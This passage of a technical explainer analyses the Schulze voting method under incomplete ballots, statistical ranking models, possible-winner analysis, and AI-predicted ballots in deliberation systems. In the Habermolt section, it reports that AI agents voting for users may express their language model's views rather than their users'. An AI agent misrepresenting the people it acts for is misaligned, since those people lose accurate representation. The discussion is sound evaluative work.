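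A proposal that nobody has compared with anything forms its own group. It has no defeats, so it also becomes a joint winner, which is another reason to require a minimum number of comparisons.

When voters in two branches have ranked only their own branch's proposals, one extra ballot can decide the overall winner. Suppose each branch has a proposal that beats all the others in that branch. If a single voter ranks the first branch's last-placed proposal above the second branch's winner, a chain of majorities leads from the first branch's winner to every proposal in the second. No chain leads back, so the first branch's winner becomes the sole winner. An organiser should therefore make sure that many ballots include proposals from both branches.

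### Which guarantees survive

The Schulze ranking remains transitive under listed-only counting. The proof only joins paths and compares their weakest links, so it works for any table of link strengths, however many voters stand behind each entry. Some other guarantees depend on every voter having compared every pair:

| Property | With listed-only counting |
|---|---|
| Transitive ranking | Holds |
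| Condorcet winner and Smith set | Hold for the majorities in the table, which may differ from those in the electorate |
| Monotonicity | Holds when voters move an option up among those they ranked |
| Reversal symmetry | Holds |
| Pareto | Can fail |
| Independence of clones | Can fail unless every voter who ranks one clone ranks them all |

Pareto fails in the following example with 25 voters, all of whom prefer a to b. Twelve rank the options abx but see only b and x, so they report b above x. Another 12 rank them xab but see only x and a, so they report x above a. The last voter sees a and b, and reports a above b.

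The majorities are b over x by 12 to 0, x over a by 12 to 0, and a over b by 1 to 0. The last is the weakest under all four standard measures, so b wins, even though every voter prefers a to b and the only voter asked to compare them said so. With full ballots, a would beat b by 25 to 0 and b could not win.

Independence of clones fails for a similar reason. Two nearly identical proposals can get quite different results against the same rival if different voters see each one, and the method then treats them as different options.

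### What questions about pairs can and cannot settle

The Schulze method needs only pairwise data, which is a clear advantage when comparisons are scattered. With enough voters, an organiser could run it without asking anyone to rank more than two options.

*Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) investigates which rules have this advantage. In its model, an organiser can ask about any set of up to t candidates and learn exactly what share of the electorate ranks them in each order. Questions about pairs are enough for Borda, minimax, Kemeny and Copeland, as they are for the Schulze method. Plurality and instant-runoff voting require questions about all m candidates at once, because even complete information about every set of m − 1 candidates does not always determine the winner.

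Pairwise comparisons are not enough to determine the plurality winner. For example, one election might have the ballots abc and cba, and another bac and cab. Every pair is tied 1 to 1 in both elections, but a and c tie for the plurality win in the first, while b and c tie in the second.

For more candidates, Halpern and colleagues keep a and b next to each other in every ranking, with a ahead of b if an even number of candidates rank above them and b ahead of a if the number is odd. A question that omits any candidate either leaves out a or b, or doesn't reveal whether the number above them is even. They use this to construct elections in which no procedure finds the plurality winner more often than a random guess, however many such questions it asks.

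They also identify every scoring rule that an organiser can compute from questions that each compare a given number of options. When the questions compare pairs, Borda is essentially the only such rule, and the number of different questions grows with m² in the worst case. These results assume exact answers, as if the number of voters were unlimited, so in practice the sample sizes above still apply to each pair.

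### The Bradley–Terry model

Statistical models can work with fewer comparisons because they assume that results for different pairs are related. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that a voter prefers i to j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ). The standard method of fitting it, maximum likelihood, chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each option's expected number of wins in the comparisons that included it equals its actual number.

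With 100 options, the model estimates 99 relative strengths, while a pairwise count estimates 4,950 majorities. When 1,000 voters each rank five options, they provide about two comparisons per pair but 200 per option.

On the top-two ballots, with listed-only counting, the estimated strengths are 1 for a, 0.45 for d, 0.29 for b and 0.24 for c, so a comes first. The model gives b only a 22% chance of beating a, although both voters who compared them prefer b. The other comparisons outweigh those two: b lost all four against d, d lost four of seven against c, and c lost all eight against a.

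Lester Ford proved in 1957 that a finite, unique estimate exists only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. A single win is enough to form a link, even if most voters preferred the other option. Without the two badc ballots, a would have no losses and b no wins, so no finite strengths would fit best.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that as m grows, the estimates become accurate for all m options at once if every pair has a large enough chance of being compared. That chance can shrink as m grows, but it must shrink more slowly than (log m)²/m, so each option needs to be compared with only a small fraction of the others. Above this minimum, the platform can show some options more often than others by any amount.

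The proof assumes that the model is correct, that the gaps between strengths are limited and that all the comparisons are independent. But a voter who ranks five options produces ten comparisons that are not independent, because if x is above y and y is above z, x must also be above z.

The more serious limitation is that one number per option cannot represent a cycle. Even when there is no cycle, the resulting ranking can contradict a majority. If voters compare every pair equally often, the model ranks the options by total wins, which is the Borda order, so it can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) shows that a wider family of such models does not always follow the majority opinion.

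Similar options can also distort the estimates. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with Elo ratings, which use the same formula on a different scale and are common in chess and in comparisons of AI systems. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A beats C only about 63% of the time. Lanctot and colleagues propose using voting rules instead, including the Schulze method, and treat each task in a test as a voter who ranks the systems. Their argument is strongest when every system attempts every task, because independence of clones can fail when the data have gaps.

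### Ranking by shares, with a margin of error

For every pair of options, Zhang's proposal takes the share of voters who prefer each one among those who ranked both. It does not assume a strength for each option. One version adds up an option's shares against all its rivals, and the other counts the rivals against which its share is more than half. With complete ballots, the first gives the Borda ranking and the second is a form of Copeland's rule.

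The main addition is a range of plausible ranks for each option. Zhang calculates a confidence interval for each option's total, then compares it with the other options' intervals to find the option's best and worst possible ranks. In rankings of 24 American football quarterbacks by 13 experts, the version that adds up shares places Andrew Luck first or second. It places Tom Brady between third and eighth and Tony Romo between fourth and eighth, so the data do not show which of those two is better.

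Those ranges may be too narrow, because the quarterback data have only 13 rankers for 24 players. In Zhang's simulations with ten options, this version reached the intended 95% confidence level when there were at least ten rankers, but with fewer rankers than options it fell short in three of the four settings. The version that counts rivals stayed above 95% throughout, but its ranges were wider.

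Zhang also assumes that the rankers judge independently of one another and that their judgements of different options are independent. The second assumption fails in an electorate with factions, where people who like one proposal tend to like others of the same kind. The shares are fair estimates only if the voters who ranked both options are typical of the rest. A pair that nobody compared has no share, and this is true of about one pair in eight when 1,000 voters each rank five of 100 options. On the top-two ballots, a and d have no share against each other, so neither has a complete total.

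For a consultation with 100 proposals and 1,000 participants, none of these methods can reliably identify the best proposal from a single round of short ballots. A better plan is to use the first round only to choose a shortlist, by average share or a Bradley–Terry model, after merging near-copies. If all 1,000 participants then rank the same eight finalists, each pair is compared 1,000 times, which is enough to distinguish a 55–45 split from a tie. The Schulze method also then has the full ballots its guarantees require.

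## Filling in missing preferences

Bottom completion and listed-only counting both leave some comparisons blank. An organiser can instead fill them in, either by considering every answer the voters might have given or by estimating the most plausible one.

### Who could still win

A completion of a short ballot is a full ranking that agrees with everything on the ballot. In *Winner determination in voting trees with incomplete preferences and weighted votes*, Lang, Pini and colleagues (2011) call a candidate a possible winner if at least one completion of the ballots elects that candidate, and a necessary winner if every completion does.

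When the 21 voters list only two names, each ballot leaves one pair open:

| Ballot | Voters | Open pair |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | 8 | b and d |
| b, a | 2 | c and d |
| c, d | 4 | a and b |
| d, b | 4 | a and c |
| d, c | 3 | a and b |

There are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, ways to complete these ballots. Every completion contains only full rankings, so margins and winning votes give the same result.

If the four voters who listed d and b all prefer c to a, c beats a by 11 to 10 and is the Condorcet winner, since it also beats b and d under every completion. If those four prefer a to c instead, and the seven voters who listed c and d prefer a to b, the weakest majority in the only cycle is d over a, and a wins. The voters' real rankings elect d. Candidate b can never win, because 15 voters put c above b and at most 13 can prefer b to any other candidate. So a, c and d are possible winners, and there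 is no necessary winner.

For d to win alone, four things must all be true:

- All seven voters who listed c and d prefer b to a.
- Both voters who listed b and a prefer d to c.
- At least three of the four voters who listed d and b prefer a to c.
- At least two of the eight voters who listed a and c prefer d to b.

An organiser who asked the right follow-up questions could therefore prove that d wins with 14 more answers, without completing all 21 ballots.

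The list of possible winners does not show how likely each one is, which depends on how the voters' open choices are correlated. The next table compares two assumptions. In the first, every voter tosses a separate coin to complete the ballot. In the second, voters who ranked the same two names in the same order all complete their ballots the same way, so there is one toss for each of the five groups.

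| Result | One toss per voter | One toss per group |
|---|---|---|
| a wins alone | 65.7% | 46.9% |
| c wins alone | 8.0% | 50.0% |
| d wins alone | 0.06% | 3.1% |
| Tie | 26.2% | none |

With separate tosses, d is the sole winner in only 1,235 completions, about one in 1,700. The real rankings are among those 1,235, because voters with the same first two choices also agreed about the rest.

### How hard it is to find the possible winners

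A computer can easily check the 21 ballots. Only the number of voters on each side of each open pair matters, so the two million completions produce 1,080 different pairwise tables. With many candidates, this kind of search becomes infeasible. A voter who ranks three of 20 candidates leaves about 356 trillion possible orders for the other 17.

For most rules there is probably no quick general method either. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) and *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains* (2020) give these results for ballots with any pattern of gaps:

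| Rule | Finding possible winners | Finding necessary winners |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Easy | Easy |
| Borda | Hard | Easy |
| Maximin | Hard | Easy |
| Bucklin | Hard | Easy |
| Copeland | Hard | Hard |
| Ranked Pairs | Hard | Hard |
| Single transferable vote | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" means NP-complete for possible winners and coNP-complete for necessary winners. One completion of the ballots is enough to show that a candidate can win, or that a candidate can lose and so is not a necessary winner, but no known algorithm always finds such a completion quickly.

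The Schulze method is not among the rules classified there. Among its closest relatives, necessary winners are easy to find under maximin but hard under Ranked Pairs. If every ballot is either complete or blank, the coalition algorithm described earlier easily finds the possible winners under the Schulze method by treating the blank ballots as the coalition.

Under Borda, finding possible winners is hard even when voters rank their best and worst candidates and leave only the middle unranked, according to *Algorithmic Techniques for Necessary and Possible Winners* (2020). It is also hard when each voter ranks a few options and gives no information about the rest, as on a consultation platform.

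A quick test can still rule out some candidates. For any two candidates x and y, it finds the strongest path from y to x when every link has its lowest possible support. It then finds the strongest path from x to y when every link has its highest possible support. If the first path is stronger, x cannot win. The 15 votes for c over b ruled out b in this way.

The test never excludes a possible winner, but it can keep candidates who cannot win, because it treats each pair separately. Lang and colleagues give the example of a single voter who prefers A to B and has not ranked C. The test allows both B over C and C over A, which would give B a path to A. But no ranking can combine these preferences with A over B, so B loses to A in every completion.

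### Dividing open choices in proportion

In his method for elections with several seats, Schulze fills in missing preferences by proportional completion. When a voter leaves a choice open, the method divides that voter among the options in the same proportions as the voters who did choose, so the count contains fractions of voters. In one of his examples, with ten candidates and four seats, one group contains 36.597383 voters.

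Suppose 45 of 100 voters prefer x to y, 15 prefer y to x, and 40 do not compare them. Filling in the missing preferences in the same three-to-one ratio gives x 30 more votes and y 10 more, so x wins by 75 to 25. x's win is fairly safe, since y would need at least 36 of the 40 missing votes to overtake x. The size of the victory is much less certain, and the Schulze method uses it to resolve cycles.

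With one seat, completing each pair in this way orders the majorities as the ratio measure does, apart from unanimous ones. It therefore relies on the same assumption, that silent voters resemble the others. The 21 voters can test this, because their full rankings are known:

| Open pair | Silent voters | Proportional division | Real preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 | 4 for a, 3 for b | all for b |
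| a and c | 4 | 2.35 for a, 1.65 for c | all for a |
| b and d | 8 | 1.23 for b, 6.77 for d | all for d |
| c and d | 2 | 1.26 for c, 0.74 for d | both for d |

The completed count elects a instead of d. The largest error is in the comparison between a and b. All eight voters who put a first compared the two, while the seven who didn't compare them prefer both c and d to either. That these seven left out the comparison suggests they belong to a different faction.

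Copying the preferences of voters with similar ballots would be better. If even one voter in each of the two groups that listed c and d had ranked every candidate, that ranking would have put b above a, and copying it would have corrected this pair. But this approach also assumes that voters who stop early agree with those who share their first choices and keep ranking.

Completing each pair separately can produce a table that no set of rankings could produce. Suppose one voter reports only x over y, another only y over z, and a third only z over x. Proportional completion makes each majority 3 to 0, for a total of nine votes. But a single ranking can agree with at most two of those three preferences, so three voters can supply at most six.

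### Predicted rankings in the Habermas Machine

A model can predict a voter's whole ranking from other information about that voter. The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, does this to help small groups agree on a written statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Groups usually had five members, and the procedure was:

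1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A smaller model reads each opinion and predicts how its author would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and selects one draft. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to obtain more finalists.
5. The participants rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze method selects the winner.
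6. The participants criticise the winner in writing, and the system uses their comments to produce a revised set of statements, which they rank again.

According to Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025), participants rank four finalists. Each person therefore supplies six real comparisons, while the model supplies 120 for each set of drafts. The final vote can correct a poor choice among the finalists but cannot bring back a draft that the predictions eliminated.

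Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with independence of clones so that very similar drafts would not split the vote. This is a good reason, since one model writes all 16 drafts from the same five opinions. But drafts are clones only if every predicted ranking places them together, with no other draft between them. Two drafts that differ only by the word "not" have similar wording but may have opposite supporters. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, reports a second reason from the paper's supplement, robustness to strategic voting. That reason is weaker because a coalition can easily calculate a successful strategy under the Schulze method. In the simulated election, participants can influence their predicted ballots only through what they write.

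The main article does not report how often the predicted rankings were correct. The explainer says the small model, which DeepMind trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that was only given instructions. Both did better than chance.

The article does report how the whole system performed. Participants preferred its statements 56% of the time to those of human mediators, who were other participants with a financial incentive, not professionals. In three further groups, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. These results show that the system writes acceptable statements, but not how much of that is due to the quality of its predictions and how much to the quality of its drafts.

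Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75% to 80% for Remesh, a consultation platform that fills in votes on statements participants have not seen. The effect of such errors depends on which voters the model gets wrong. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer x to y, and a model predicts 80 of the 100 preferences correctly. If its error rate is the same for both groups, x still wins, by 56 to 44. If all 20 errors concern supporters of x, y wins by 60 to 40.

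Predicting only each person's most likely ranking can also overstate agreement. Suppose the model gives each of five participants a 60% chance of preferring x to y. Their most likely rankings all put x above y, so x wins the count 5 to 0. If their preferences are independent, the probability that all five prefer x is only about 8%, and the probability that most prefer y is about 32%.

### AI representatives in Habermolt

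*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where participants do not have to be present for the vote. An AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on the user's views, and joins discussions on the user's behalf. The agent writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The platform uses the Schulze method to select the winner and recounts whenever something changes. Users can correct anything their agent has submitted.

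New statements can arrive at any time, including after many agents have voted. The platform places each new statement at the median rank of every existing ranking, where it stays until an agent moves it. This placement can strongly favour the new statement, although Low and colleagues call it unbiased. The Schulze method also needs only a pairwise table, not the complete rankings that they say it requires.

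With three existing statements, the median rank is second. A new statement placed second on every ballot loses only to a statement that more than half of the agents rank first. If every existing statement has fewer than half of the first places, the new statement beats all three and wins, even though none of these agents has compared it with anything. It would be safer to leave a new statement out of the count until enough agents have ranked it.

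Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users. Each method's score is the share of clear verdicts in which its statement beat one written by a single language model call, so that baseline has a score of 0.50. The judges also rated each statement from 1 to 5 on how specific and usable it was as policy.

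| Method | Representation, GPT judge | Representation, Claude judge | Usability, GPT judge | Usability, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schulze on the agents' rankings | 0.62 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Bradley–Terry on the same rankings | 0.57 | 0.88 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One call, baseline | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| One call, "be specific" | 0.26 | 0.87 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One call, "strongest position" | 0.42 | 0.71 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

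The other five methods scored between 0.11 and 0.42 for representation. In two of them, a language model wrote 15 statements for the agents to rank, and a Bradley–Terry model determined the winner. In the other three, the agents wrote statements based on their own users' opinions. One of these methods selected the Bradley–Terry winner, another selected the most widely acceptable of the Bradley–Terry top three, and the third selected the statement most open to disagreement.

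Both judges gave the Schulze method the highest representation score, but its lead over Bradley–Terry is only 0.05. With ten discussions, that is little evidence in its favour, especially as the judges' scores differ by 0.31 for the Schulze statements and by 0.61 for the "be specific" ones. Neither judge is a user. Changing the voting rule mattered less than changing who wrote the statements, and this finding is more reliable.

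The agents' opinions also seem to reflect their language models, not just their users. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same phrase. Across the platform, such opinions were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those based on an interview about the topic (0.649). The people in the two groups may differ, so this does not prove that the agents misrepresented anyone. But users rarely check their agents' opinions, and only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform's own system had ever revised one.

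### What the guarantees cover

The Schulze method's guarantees apply to the rankings it receives. If the model's predicted rankings have a Condorcet winner, the method elects that option, whether or not it would beat every other option in a real vote. If every predicted ranking puts x above y, y cannot win, even if every participant prefers y to x.

Monotonicity has a similar limit. Moving x up on a predicted ballot cannot hurt x, but a participant who writes a more favorable opinion of x could still hurt it, because the model might then rank x lower. Giving every ballot equal weight does not ensure equal influence either. If the model predicts common views more accurately than unusual ones, people with unusual views have less control over their own ballots.

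Predicting more ballots does not solve this. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but a model that consistently misreads one kind of opinion repeats the error on every ballot where that opinion matters. A majority of 5,000 to 3,000 may then rest on one mistaken assumption.

Revel and Pénigaud warn against using such systems for binding decisions. They see the results as a guide to help a group understand its own views. That limit makes sense when nobody has confirmed the ballots. The Habermas Machine's result has a stronger basis because participants rank the finalists themselves in a final vote.

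### Checks on completed ballots

An organiser who fills in missing preferences can test how much the result depends on them:

1. **Find the possible winners first.** If only one option can win, there is no need to predict anything. Otherwise, publish which open comparisons could change the result.
2. **Hide some real answers.** Ask a random group of voters for full rankings, cut those ballots to the usual length, complete them, and compare the results with the originals. About 250 independent comparisons are enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within five percentage points.
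3. **Compare the accuracy with a simple guess.** If 75% of voters prefer x to y, predicting x for everyone is right 75% of the time. Report the errors separately for each faction and each close pair, since a good average can hide a reversed majority.
4. **Complete the ballots many times.** Draw each ranking according to the model's probabilities instead of always using the most likely one, recount, and report how often each option wins. Then repeat the test with errors that affect a whole faction at once.
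5. **Let the voters decide among the finalists.** Include every option that wins in a substantial share of the completions, and count only the rankings that voters submit themselves.

The fourth check needs both kinds of draw. On the two-name ballots, separate coin tosses make candidate a the clear favourite, while tosses for whole groups put c slightly ahead. Neither gives much chance to d, who wins on the full rankings, so an organiser who used these draws to choose the finalists could still leave d out. The organiser would discover this only by getting further answers from the voters.
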